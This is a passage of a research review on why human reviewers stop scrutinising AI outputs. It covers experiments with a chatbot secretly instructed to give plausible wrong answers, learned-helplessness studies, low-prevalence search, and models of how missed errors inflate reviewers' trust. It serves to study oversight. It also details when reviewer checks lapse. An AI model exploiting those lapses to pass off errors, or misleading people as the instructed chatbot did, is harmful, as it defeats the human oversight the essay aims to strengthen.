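In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how often people adopt wrong answers from an AI. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Across three experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 people solved puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

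Some participants could consult a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. People with the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

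The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because the chatbot recommended a mistake that many people make anyway. People without the chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. People in the chatbot group solved 71.0% of the puzzles where its advice was correct and 31.5% where it was wrong. The wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, averaged over people who opened the chat and people who did not. It also matched many participants' first thought, so it would rarely have conflicted with what they were already thinking. An error that contradicted common sense would have been easier to catch.

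People with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it (77.0% compared with 65.3% on average), even though about half of its advice was wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong advice. Participants who trusted AI more were also more likely to adopt its wrong answers. An increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of doing so. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to adopt wrong answers.

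Time pressure does not seem to explain these results. In the second experiment, with 485 participants, people who had 30 seconds per puzzle followed the chatbot's wrong advice 72.3% of the time, and people without a limit followed it 74.6% of the time. The time limit did reduce accuracy overall.

The third experiment, with 450 participants, provides evidence on whether people can learn to reject wrong advice. Half received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Because the same group received both the rewards and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

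The incentives and feedback also made people better at the puzzles. On a single puzzle without the chatbot, the group that received them scored 64.2% and the control group 42.4%. When the chatbot's advice was wrong, the scores were 45.5% and 30.7%. Each group did worse with wrong advice than without the chatbot, by about 19 points in the first group and 12 in the control group. One unaided puzzle per person gives only a rough baseline, so the incentives and feedback may not have made the drop larger, but there is no sign that they made it smaller. Some of the extra rejections may have come from better reasoning about the puzzles rather than more suspicion of the AI.

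In this experiment, people rated their confidence after each puzzle, and their ratings were about the same whether the chatbot's advice had been right or wrong. This suggests that wrong advice seldom made them doubtful. The evidence is indirect, because the ratings include puzzles on which people never opened the chat, and nobody asked participants what they had been thinking. Participants were also looking for help with a problem, not judging finished work. A reviewer told to look for errors may be more alert.

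### Polished work and reported habits

For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic used AI classifiers to look for signs of scrutiny in 9,830 conversations with Claude, its AI model, from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude had produced a document, a program or some other finished item. The share of users who clarified their goal was 14.7 percentage points higher in these conversations than in the others, but users did less to evaluate the result. The share who checked facts was 3.7 points lower, the share who questioned Claude's reasoning 3.1 points lower, and the share who pointed out missing context 5.2 points lower.

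One would expect these differences if a finished appearance discourages doubt, but Anthropic offers two other explanations. Factual precision may matter less in such tasks, as when designing a user interface, and people may test the product outside the conversation. A developer who copies a program and runs it is checking it, but the chat doesn't show this. To isolate the effect of polish, an experiment would have to give people the same content in rough and polished versions.

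Users' own accounts suggest that many check AI outputs regardless of how much they trust the AI. For *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students and frequent chatbot users. About 67% agreed that they double-checked a chatbot's information before acting on it, and about 37% agreed that they generally trusted its answers. Trust and checking had almost no linear relationship in this sample (r = .01, 95% confidence interval −.15 to +.17).

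This result makes sense if people can trust a chatbot and still routinely check its facts. Some of the details fit that reading. When Pyae asked which outputs people always verified, 68.0% chose factual content and 36.6% chose creative ideas, so they seem to have checked more carefully where an error would matter more.

However, the correlation is sensitive to five participants who gave the same response to all ten questions, a pattern that pushes correlations upwards. Without them, r was −.12, with an interval from −.28 to +.04, which is compatible with a modest tendency to check less as trust increases. Pyae also measured trust and checking with one question each, and imprecise measures can hide a real relationship.

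General trust may also matter less than confidence in the AI on a particular task, as in the survey by Lee and colleagues. Asking whether someone "generally" trusts a chatbot can miss that confidence. Shaw and Nave did find an effect of general trust, but they recorded which answers people adopted, whereas Pyae recorded what people said about their habits.

### Feeling no doubt and being unable to settle it

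Checking can seem futile only to a reviewer who suspects an error. One reviewer may approve a faulty output because they notice nothing wrong. Another may approve the same output despite suspecting an error, because they have no way to find out. The source might be in a language they can't read, or the calculation might take a week to repeat.

Most of the evidence so far is about people who felt little doubt. Shaw and Nave's participants were as confident after bad advice as after good, and the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were usually confident in code whose defects they had missed. Fewer findings concern people who doubted an output but could not resolve the doubt. The 58 people in Lee and colleagues' survey who had trouble inspecting an AI's output may include some of them.

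A manager could distinguish reviewers who noticed nothing from those who already suspected an error by telling them that one of today's outputs contains an error. This gives the first group a reason to search. The second group learns little from it and needs something else, such as access to the source, an expert to ask or more time.

According to Sperber and colleagues' theory of epistemic vigilance, a listener accepts a claim if no reason for doubt turns up. A reviewer with an unresolved doubt has such a reason, so the theory gives no grounds for expecting them to accept the output. In conversation, a listener with a doubt could disbelieve the speaker, leave the matter open, or decide that the speaker probably knows better, as someone with only a vague idea of Gil's job might. A reviewer who defers to the AI because it probably knows better does accept the output, but their doubt has been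 resolved.

Reviewers usually can't leave an output undecided, because the queue requires a verdict. They can still reject the output, ask for evidence or pass it to someone else. But a reviewer can also approve an output while thinking it may well be wrong. To explain why, we have to look at the consequences of each verdict.

In the running example, a missed defect costs the team 2,000 and a wrong rejection costs 200. Suppose a reviewer doubts a code change, cannot investigate further, and now puts the chance of a defect at q. If the team acts on every rejection, approving the change costs 2,000q on average and rejecting it costs 200(1 − q), so rejecting is cheaper when q is above 1/11, or about 9%. The reviewer should therefore approve a change with the usual 5% risk, but reject it if a doubt raises the risk to 20%.

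The consequences may be different for the reviewer. If they bear only a tenth of the loss from a missed defect but all the trouble from a wrong rejection, they will prefer to approve until q reaches 50%. At a risk of 20%, they would approve the change while still suspecting it, which is a sensible response to their own incentives. The theory of vigilance explains why they suspect the change, but whether they approve it depends on these incentives and on what they have come to expect from objecting.

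## What learned-helplessness experiments show about giving up

Reviewers learn partly from past attempts what to expect from objecting, or from looking for errors at all. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning in animals and students since the 1960s, under the name "learned helplessness". The researchers wanted to know why animals and people who have failed to change an outcome stop trying, and why they may stay passive once trying would work.

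### Dogs that stopped trying to escape

*Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) compared three groups of eight dogs. In the "escape" group, each dog lay restrained in a hammock and received 64 electric shocks, which it could end by pressing a panel with its head. Dogs in the "yoked" group received similar shocks, but their panels did nothing. A control group received no shocks. A day later, every dog had ten trials in a two-compartment box. On each trial the lights dimmed, and a shock followed ten seconds later unless the dog jumped over a barrier into the other compartment. Jumping after the shock began still ended it.

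Six of the eight yoked dogs failed to escape on at least nine of the ten trials, compared with one dog in the control group and none in the escape group.

In the standard yoked design, each animal without control is paired with one that can stop the shocks for both. Since the two receive identical shocks, any later difference between them must come from having or lacking control. Seligman and Maier used a looser version. They set the length of each shock for the yoked dogs to the escape group's average on that trial, so shock lengths matched between the groups but not between individual dogs.

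Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did would end a shock. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) defines control in terms of probability. An animal controls an outcome if the outcome is more or less likely when the animal acts than when it does not. If the two probabilities are equal for everything the animal might do, it has no control. Maier and Seligman argued that animals can learn that they have no control and expect this to continue, which removes the reason to try. The expectation also makes it harder to notice that control has returned. About a third of the dogs that had earlier received inescapable shocks jumped the barrier successfully after a few trials and then went back to enduring the shocks.

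Of about 150 dogs that received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969, around a third did not become helpless and later escaped as well as untreated dogs. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' lives before the laboratory explained the difference. In a 1967 experiment that supports this explanation, dogs that had learned to escape in the box before their session in the hammock pressed the useless panels more often than other dogs and still escaped normally afterwards.

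### Loud noises and unsolvable problems

Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, adapted the experiment for 96 students, using a loud tone instead of shocks. Some students could stop the tone by pressing a button, some had a button that did nothing, and some skipped this stage. All of them then had to stop the tone by sliding a knob from side to side. Students whose button had done nothing failed on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13% for students with a working button and 11% for those who skipped the first stage.

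Hiroto did not match the amount of noise the two groups heard, although Maier and Seligman later described the experiment as if he had. Students without control heard five seconds of noise per trial, while those with control heard an average of 1.4 seconds. The extra noise might have caused the difference between the groups, although both rated the tone about equally unpleasant. In *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) fixed this problem by pairing students across the groups and giving each pair identical tones. Students without control still learned to escape more slowly.

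Hiroto also told half the students that stopping the tone in the second stage depended on their skill, and the other half that it was a guessing game controlled by the experimenter. The knob worked the same way for everyone. Students who thought they were guessing avoided an average of 3.2 tones, and those who thought skill mattered avoided 6.1. The instructions had no clear effect on how often students failed to escape a tone once it had started. Even so, the result suggests that a few sentences about who controls the outcome can reduce effort in people who have not yet failed at the task.

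One of Hiroto and Seligman's experiments is closer to reviewing because it began with judgements rather than noise. Students looked at pairs of patterns and tried to work out which feature, such as the colour of a letter, the experimenter had chosen as correct. For some students, no feature was correct. The experimenter said "correct" or "incorrect" according to a fixed list, then rejected whatever answer they gave at the end. These students later did worse at escaping noise and solving anagrams than students given solvable problems, though not on every measure. A reviewer whose manager upholds or overturns verdicts for reasons unrelated to the output would get similarly useless feedback.

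People do not always respond this way. In *Effects of experimentally induced expectancies of external control*, Roth and Bootzin (1974) gave random feedback to some of their 28 students and found that these students then made more attempts than the others to control an unpleasant event. Roth and Bootzin suggested that losing a little control might make people try harder, while losing a lot might make them stop. A reviewer who has just had a report ignored may check the next output more carefully, perhaps to build a better case.

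### Passivity as the default

In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation of the animal experiments. They now think that passivity is the default response to prolonged aversive events, and that animals learn control rather than helplessness. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes problems with the original theory. The effects of inescapable shock usually lasted only two or three days, which is strange if the animal had learned a fact about the world. Inescapable shock also disturbed sleep, reduced appetite and increased fear, none of which obviously follows from a belief that trying is useless.

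In the revised account, long exposure to shock strongly activates neurons that release serotonin in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem, and this produces the passivity and fear. If the animal can end the shocks, circuits in its prefrontal cortex detect that control and dampen the response. The experience of control also changes how the prefrontal cortex responds to later adverse events, which protects the animal.

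The yoked design could not settle which theory was right, because both predict that animals without control become passive and animals with control do not. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes an intervention that could. Researchers silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that were able to end their shocks. The rats still learned to end them, so under the original theory they had learned nothing harmful and should have behaved normally later. They became passive anyway, which showed that being able to end the shocks protected a rat only if this part of its brain was working.

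The two theories lead to different advice for managers. If people learn helplessness, managers should prevent long runs of failure or correct the belief they leave behind. If people learn control, reviewers need to experience finding errors and getting them fixed, and sparing them from failure would do less. But the biological evidence comes mostly from male rats under intense stress. Reviewing code or briefings involves nothing comparable to prolonged shock, so this evidence gives little reason to think that office workers are passive by default when they do it.

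### How often effort pays off

An animal without control also finds that its efforts are rarely rewarded and that the average reward is low. Any of these three conditions could make it stop trying. Teodorescu and Erev (2014), in *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*, designed an experiment to separate them and concluded that reward prevalence, which is how often an effort is rewarded rather than the average size of the reward, matters most.

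In their experiment, 120 students at the Technion in Israel each saw a grid of 120 keys and pressed one on each of 100 trials. When students pressed a new key, they either gained ten points or lost one. When they pressed a key they had already tried, their score didn't change. The chance that a new key would gain points was fixed at 0.1 for some students, 0.2 for others and 1 for the rest, and students had to learn the payoffs from experience. At all three probabilities, new keys earned more on average than familiar ones, so it was always best to keep exploring.

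Half the students had control throughout. For the first 50 trials, each of the others received a reward only when a matched student with control did, regardless of their own key presses. They still lost a point for every new key they tried, so exploring was a waste during these trials. From trial 51, their own choices determined their rewards.

The table shows the results and two calculations from the payoffs. The last column gives the chance that someone who recalls three random tries under normal control remembers no reward.

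| Chance of reward | Average gain from a new key | Students with control | Students who lost and regained control | Chance of recalling no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 points | Exploration fell from about 70% to 40% | Exploration fell from about 70% to 40% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 points | Exploration stayed at about 70% | Exploration fell to about 40% and stayed low after control returned | 51% |
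| 1 | 10 points | Exploration remained higher while the others lacked control | Exploration recovered as soon as control returned | 0% |

The classic pattern of helplessness, in which a past loss of control keeps people passive, appeared only at 0.2. At 0.1, students who had never lost control gave up just as much as those who had. When every new key paid, the loss of control had no lasting effect. Even at 0.2, the gap between the groups was clear in trials 51 to 75 but no longer statistically significant in the last 25 trials (p = .09).

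Students' sense of control did not explain their behaviour. When Teodorescu and Erev asked how far rewards had depended on their actions, the groups gave similar ratings. The researchers also asked students to predict another player's outcomes, and measured perceived control by how much the predicted chance of a reward varied with the player's choice. On this measure, students who had lost control differed from the others only when every new key gave a reward. When the chance of a reward from a new key was 0.2, they perceived about as much control as the others but explored much less.

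Teodorescu and Erev suggest that people decide whether to explore by recalling a few past attempts rather than averaging over all of them. At a reward chance of 0.1, most samples of three contain only losses, so exploring looks like a bad idea even though it is worthwhile on average. At 0.2, nearly half the samples contain a reward, which keeps many people exploring. Losing control makes people more likely to stop. If a student's rewards depend on a partner who explores 70% of the time and succeeds on a fifth of those tries, the student receives a reward on only 14% of trials. Samples of three tries then contain no reward 64% of the time. A student who starts exploring less also takes longer to replace these discouraging memories with better ones.

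A computer model based on this idea reproduced the main results. It also offers an explanation for why Maier and Seligman found that rats became helpless only when escape was fairly difficult, such as when it took three lever presses. If escape is easy, almost every attempt succeeds, so even a rat with a history of inescapable shock soon recovers.

The evidence against average reward as the reason students stopped is weaker than the evidence against perceived control. At 0.1, a new key gained only a tenth of a point on average, so students lost very little by stopping. Someone who tried 50 new keys at those odds would also have about a 43% chance of losing points overall. Many students may therefore have stopped because they had lost points by exploring, without relying on small samples. With only 20 students in each group, the size of the differences is also somewhat uncertain.

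### An experiment that points back to control

Hew and Bramley (2026), in *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had 93 people play an online game with three sliders. Players could move two of the sliders, and earned five points for each 2.5-second step in which the third was inside a target zone. The sliders influenced one another in ways the players had to discover. Players lost one point for each step in which they moved a slider. If they did nothing, they lost no points, but the third slider rarely stayed in the zone.

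Hew and Bramley varied players' control and the width of their target zone in a 2 × 2 design. Half the players had high control during three training rounds, with strong, steady links between the sliders and little random movement. The other half had low control, with weak, erratic links and a lot of random movement. Within each half, some players had a target zone twice as wide as the others', which made rewards easier to get. In three test rounds afterwards, everyone had high control but kept the same target zone.

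Players who had trained with low control intervened less in the test (β = −4.57 interventions, p = .010). The width of the target zone made no significant difference (β = −0.68, p = .696). Players felt more in control if they had a wide zone or had trained with high control, but neither this feeling nor correctly identifying a link between the sliders helped to predict how often they intervened.

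The two experiments differ in how much skill they required. In the grid, exploring meant pressing another key, and participants needed no skill to benefit once control returned. In the slider game, players had to learn how a system worked, and those who had trained on a noisy version may have learned less about how to steer it. In the test, the noisy-version group improved more slowly within each round than the other players. Some of them may have intervened less because they were worse at the game, even if they still believed that intervening could work. Players with low control and a narrow zone scored no better in the test than they would have by doing nothing, so holding back was not obviously a mistake for them.

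The width of the zone was also probably not a good test of reward prevalence. For every intervention in training, Hew and Bramley worked out whether the player received a reward and whether it would have come anyway. Players could see only whether a reward followed. By Hew and Bramley's counts, a reward followed about 22% of interventions with high control and 8% with low control, but 18% with a wide zone and 12% with a narrow one. Changing control therefore affected how often effort seemed to be rewarded more than changing the zone did, so reward prevalence could still explain part of the effect of control. This comparison is rough because the counts for the low-control groups include no rewards that would have come anyway. Hew and Bramley attribute this to the weak links between the sliders.

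However, a wider zone made rewards more frequent, and players still did not intervene more in the test. A strong version of Teodorescu and Erev's theory would predict at least some increase. Hew and Bramley note that the relationship may not be linear, which would fit the grid experiment, where moving from 0.1 to 0.2 changed the behaviour of students with control. Settling this would require an experiment that keeps the share of rewarded actions equal while varying how much those actions contribute to the reward.

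### When past failures carry over to a new task

Neither experiment explains why someone who failed at one task would give up on a different one. To do so, they must treat the old task as evidence about the new one. *Learned helplessness and generalization* (Lieder, Goodman and Huys, 2013) addresses this problem. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* contains a model that separates specific beliefs about what actions achieve in one context from a general belief about what they achieve anywhere. In one simulation, a red cue leads to a shock 90% of the time whatever the artificial learner does. A black cue then appears, and pulling a chain prevents the shock 90% of the time. The modellers compared a learner given 500 trials with the red cue to one given 7,000, expecting the amount of experience to affect its general belief about control.

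Some evidence suggests that people hold general beliefs of this kind. In *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour*, people did two different tasks in which they could take a costly action to avoid a possible bad outcome. They brought much the same expectation of success to both tasks, and it was fairly stable when researchers measured it again. More optimistic people also reported more positive moods. Two reviewers with the same tool and training may therefore start with different views about whether checking will work.

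Carrying over experience from an old tool can keep a reviewer from checking with a better one. Suppose a reviewer made 400 checks with the old tool and found one defect. In the running example, a ten-minute check is worthwhile if at least one in 200 finds a defect that the team then fixes, so the reviewer sensibly stops. The team then introduces a better tool, with which one check in 40 finds a defect. If the reviewer pools old and new experience, the combined rate would take about 50 checks with the new tool to reach one in 200. Until then, the pooled rate makes each check look like a waste, so a reviewer who follows it never makes those 50 checks. A reviewer who treats the new tool as a fresh start isn't held back by the old results.

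Low control also affects how much people think before they act. In *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning* (2013), Lieder, Goodman and Huys treat thinking as effort that a person spends to make a better choice. When people have little control, their options lead to similar results, so they gain little by working out which is best. For the same reason, checking an AI output is less valuable when the reviewer has little authority over what happens next.

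In Lieder and colleagues' model, believing that one has little control also makes past results less informative about what to do next. Simulated decision-makers with this belief became less likely to repeat a choice that had led to a gain or avoid one that had led to a loss, as researchers had previously found in people with major depression. If this carries over to review, a reviewer who feels powerless may check less and also learn less from the errors that are found. In the model, giving up is a reasonable response to a belief. If that belief is out of date, evidence that the reviewer's verdicts now make a difference would be more useful than telling the reviewer to try harder, which leaves the belief unchanged.

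### From the laboratory to the review queue

The find rate is the nearest equivalent in review to reward prevalence. At 2.5% in the running example, it is much lower than the lowest chance of reward in the grid experiment. A reviewer who recalls three random checks has a 93% chance of remembering no find, and would have to recall 28 to have even odds of remembering one. Yet each check is worth 30.5 on average after the costs of review and false alarms. If reviewers judge by small samples, many will come to see checking as futile even though it is well worth doing. Better skills would help only modestly, because a reviewer who caught every defect would still recall three fruitless checks 86% of the time.

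A reviewer's control depends on the detection chance (d) and on authority (a), the chance that the team acts on a report. By Maier and Seligman's definition, a reviewer has control to the extent that checking changes the result. A defective code change always goes through if nobody checks it. If someone does, the chance that the team fixes it is d × a, or 50% in the running example when the team acts on every report. The reviewer therefore has considerable control over defects, even though almost every check finds nothing.

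Reward prevalence and control can lead to different predictions about who gives up. Suppose a code reviewer finds defects in 2.5% of checks and their team fixes all of them, while a policy reviewer finds errors in 15% of briefings and their office never corrects any. If people persist because they have control, the code reviewer should keep checking and the policy reviewer should stop. If people persist because effort is often rewarded, the policy reviewer should keep going longer than the code reviewer, provided that finding an error is itself rewarding. If only a correction feels rewarding, the policy reviewer should stop under either theory. We would therefore learn little from seeing which reviewer gives up first unless we also knew what each counts as success.

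No published experiment appears to have tested learned helplessness in people who review AI outputs. Dissanayake and colleagues measured how often people resolved silent defects, but did not vary whether those people had been able to find earlier defects. Shaw and Nave gave some participants feedback and payment, but none of them first went through a period when their efforts could not succeed.

We should be careful about filling this gap with results from dogs and students. A dog that fails to jump feels the shock itself, whereas a missed error usually harms someone else later, and the reviewer may never hear of it. Approving an output also ends the task, so giving up brings the reviewer relief. Pain does not seem essential, since people also became less persistent after unsolvable problems and after losing points in a grid, but these setbacks were much milder than shocks and may work through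 a different process.

The tasks also differ in their feedback. A student who pressed a new key learned at once whether it had worked, but a reviewer who finds no errors doesn't know whether the output was correct or the check missed something, and so may not notice when checking starts to work. However, finding no errors can be reassuring, unlike losing a point. Some reviewers may see that reassurance as the purpose of the job, in which case they would find checking rewarding far more often than they find errors.

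Review is also paid work that may continue for years, while the grid experiment lasted about 15 minutes and the slider game about 20. Professional pride, a manager's attention or fear of blame may keep people checking long after a student would have stopped pressing new keys. Long experience could equally make the habit of not checking harder to break. The laboratory results cannot show which effect is stronger. Even the students who explored least in the grid tried new keys on about 40% of trials, so they had reduced their effort but were far from giving up.

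A reviewer who stops checking because errors are impossible to find shows learned helplessness only if they still don't check once errors can be found. Researchers could test for this with the yoked design used in helplessness experiments. One group would review outputs with errors they could find. Each person in a second, yoked group would be paired with someone in the first and would see errors corrected whenever that partner found one, regardless of what they did themselves. Both groups, along with newcomers who hadn't done the first task, would then review outputs with errors that a careful check would expose. If the yoked reviewers checked less than the newcomers, their earlier lack of control would have had a lasting effect. Repeating the experiment at several error rates would show whether people with full control also give up when they rarely find errors.

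## How repeated checking teaches reviewers to stop

Ordinary review can discourage checking even when the reviewer can find errors and the team acts on every report. Most checks find no errors, and the reviewer has to decide what that means.

### A run of checks that find nothing

If each check has a chance p × d of finding a real error, the chance that n checks in a row find nothing is:

(1 − p·d)^n

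Suppose that 5% of outputs contain an error and a very good reviewer catches 80% of those errors. Ten checks will still find nothing 66% of the time. If only 2% of outputs contain an error and the reviewer catches 30% of them, 50 checks will find nothing 74% of the time. At ten minutes per check, that reviewer will probably work for more than eight hours without finding an error.

Error rates this low occur in practice. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on AI-written clinical summaries, which contained invented statements in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A reader could easily miss any one of these errors, but they add up when a hospital produces many summaries.

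A run of checks that finds no errors can also mean either that errors are rare or that the reviewer is missing them. If 2% of outputs contain an error and a reviewer catches 30% of those errors, the reviewer will find an error in 0.6% of checks. A reviewer who catches every error will find them at the same rate if only 0.6% of outputs contain one. Both reviewers have a 74% chance of finding nothing in 50 checks, but over 1,000 checks the first misses 14 errors on average and the second misses none. Reviewers can't tell which situation they are in from the errors they find.

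### The advice to verify everything

Universities, employers and professional bodies often tell people to use AI but always verify its output. Rowe (2026), in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, argues that this advice has a stated aim, to teach students how to check, and an unstated one, to have them discover for themselves through repeated checking that AI is unreliable. The second aim depends on students catching errors. As models improve, they make fewer errors, and those that remain are plausible, fluent and often in areas where checking was always hard. Students therefore check, find nothing and trust the AI more.

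Rowe thinks the habit of checking also weakens through extinction, the process by which a learned behaviour fades when it stops bringing a reward. Checking an AI's answer always takes effort and seldom brings a visible benefit. Drivers, by contrast, trust a satnav without checking it because a wrong turn soon becomes obvious, they know what caused it, and they lose perhaps ten minutes.

The reward of finding an error can quickly become rare. If a reviewer catches half of all errors, cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.5% raises the average number of checks needed to find one from 40 to 400. If the remaining errors are also harder to spot, so that the reviewer catches only a tenth of them, the average rises to 2,000. A reviewer who does 100 checks a day would then find about one error every four working weeks.

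Rowe's essay presents an argument but no data, and either of its two mechanisms could occur without the other. Students who trust a model more as it improves are right to do so unless their trust grows faster than its accuracy. A student could also lose the habit of checking without changing their opinion of the model, for instance by judging whether checking is worthwhile from a few checks they remember, as people may have done in Teodorescu and Erev's grid experiment.

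Rowe would instead teach students to recognise which claims they can check independently, and to practise where checking brings a result. That is sensible for a course, but a reviewer whose employer wants a verdict on every output can't review only the checkable ones.

### How people update their trust in an AI

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, gives a mathematical account of how trust affects checking. The theory concerns people who practise judging whether evidence supports a claim, with an AI assistant's verdict in front of them. After each claim they read a correct explanation from another source, which also shows whether the assistant was right. Their belief about its reliability is:

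ρ̂ = (κ·ρ₀ + m)/(κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the reliability reviewers were told to expect, n is the number of verdicts they have seen, and m is the number that were right. The weight κ is the number of verdicts that would count as much to them as the initial statement.

A second equation gives the probability that they check the evidence for a claim:

q = T + (1 − T)·h(ρ̂, s, ℓ)

T is 1 if the task requires a check and 0 if people can copy the assistant's verdict. When they can copy it, the chance of a check is h. This chance falls as the assistant seems more reliable or as checking takes more effort (ℓ), and it rises with people's confidence in their own judgement (s).

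Trattner simulated people who could copy an assistant's verdict on each of 24 practice claims. They checked 16% of claims on average when told, correctly, that the assistant was always right. When told that it sometimes erred, they checked 40% if it was in fact always right and 57% if it did sometimes err. The warning increased checking, but its effect faded as people saw more correct verdicts. Trattner infers that a general notice that AI can make mistakes, with no error rate, would have a small effect that fades wherever users see the AI being right.

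These percentages depend on the parameter values Trattner chose, and nobody has tested the theory on people. Trattner also excludes practice without correct feedback and the everyday oversight of AI.

### When nobody reveals the missed errors

Most reviewers don't get such feedback. We can still use the updating equation to show what might happen to them if we assume that they count an output as correct whenever they find no error in it.

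Suppose a reviewer starts out believing that an AI is right 90% of the time, and gives that belief as much weight as 20 checked outputs, 18 of them correct. Ten of the next 100 outputs are wrong. If the reviewer learned the truth about each output, the belief would stay at (18 + 90)/120, or 90%. Without that feedback, a reviewer who catches only three of the errors counts 97 outputs as correct, including the seven missed errors. The belief then rises to (18 + 97)/120, or about 96%, even though the AI has not improved.

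More experience would make this belief less accurate, because the reviewer mistakes the rate at which they find errors for the rate at which errors occur. As the number of outputs grows, the starting belief matters less, and the error rate the reviewer perceives settles at p × d, which is 3% in this case.

This mistake can lead reviewers to stop making worthwhile checks. If the error rate in the running example fell to 1.5%, a ten-minute check that catches half of all defects would be worth 15 and cost 10, ignoring false alarms. A reviewer who overlooks the missed errors and takes the find rate of 0.75% for the error rate will value the check at only 7.5 and stop.

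A reviewer who knew that they caught 30% of errors could estimate from three finds that there were about ten. But they can't work out that percentage from their finds alone. They also need to learn about errors they missed, for example from a later investigation or from planted errors. False alarms distort the estimated error rate in the other direction, because a reviewer who wrongly rejects good outputs and never finds out will think the AI errs more often than it does.

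Once the reviewer stops checking, they no longer get even this imperfect evidence. After another 1,000 unread outputs, their estimate of the AI's reliability will rise from 96% to 99.6% if they treat those outputs as correct, or stay at 96% if they ignore them. In either case, nothing in the queue gives them a reason to start checking again.

Bad luck can therefore have a lasting effect. If 100 reviewers in the running example each give up when they find nothing in their first 50 checks, about 28 will stop, even though they use the same AI as the others, are just as skilled and would gain from continuing.

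An event outside the review queue, such as a customer's complaint, may lead a reviewer to start checking again. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who began verifying more after an AI cited an article that did not exist. But a defect may cause no trouble until months later, when nobody connects it with the approval.

The AI may also get worse after reviewers have come to trust it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* gives the hypothetical example of a heart-screening system that works well for months and then starts missing murmurs. Under Trattner's equation, trust would fall slowly even if reviewers learned of every error. Someone who had seen 1,000 correct verdicts would believe the system to be 99.8% reliable. If it then got 20 of the next 100 cases wrong, their belief would fall only to 98%. This happens because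 the equation gives old and new verdicts equal weight, which real people may not do.

### Why people miss rare targets

Research on visual search suggests that people may become less likely to detect each error as errors become rarer, rather than equally likely, as assumed so far. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for a target that appeared in either 50% or 1% of displays. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones. At those rates, when the target is 50 times rarer, people find it about 66 times less often.

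Later researchers found the same effect with baggage scans, mammograms and road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may account for part of the gap.

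Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, and this shift was large (a standardised difference of 1.80). Their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change (0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be an overestimate. The results still suggest that when errors are rare, a reviewer could start dismissing real signs of them without losing any skill.

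The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every display whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, which encourages people to keep giving that answer. People without feedback may wonder whether they are missing something. Some reviewers may wonder this too. They would then not count every clean check as proof of a correct output, so their trust would rise less than in the calculation above.

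The compared studies also differed in other ways, and the confidence interval for the difference only just excludes zero. However, Caruso and colleagues cite more direct evidence from experiments by Lyu and colleagues, in which novices and experts looked for abnormal blood cells. Both groups became more reluctant to report rare cells only when they received feedback. Feedback may therefore correct reviewers' inflated belief in the AI and also, if errors really are rare, make them more reluctant to report one.

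Another explanation is that people's minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other, and nobody received feedback. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference between the groups. The study did not control whose mind wandered, so it cannot rule out a common cause such as boredom. But if mind wandering does cause the misses, some people miss rare targets without deciding that the search is pointless.

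All these participants knew what they were looking for, and most searches lasted seconds. Code reviewers spend minutes on a change and don't know what form an error will take. The findings make it plausible that rare errors are easier to miss in review, but they don't show by how much.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In 2022, before chatbots were widely used, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether people put less effort into their work when they have a better AI. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software engineering job and select candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua could score each decision.

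Some recruiters worked alone, while others received AI recommendations that were correct about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. All recruiters received feedback on the first 12 applications but not on the 32 that counted.

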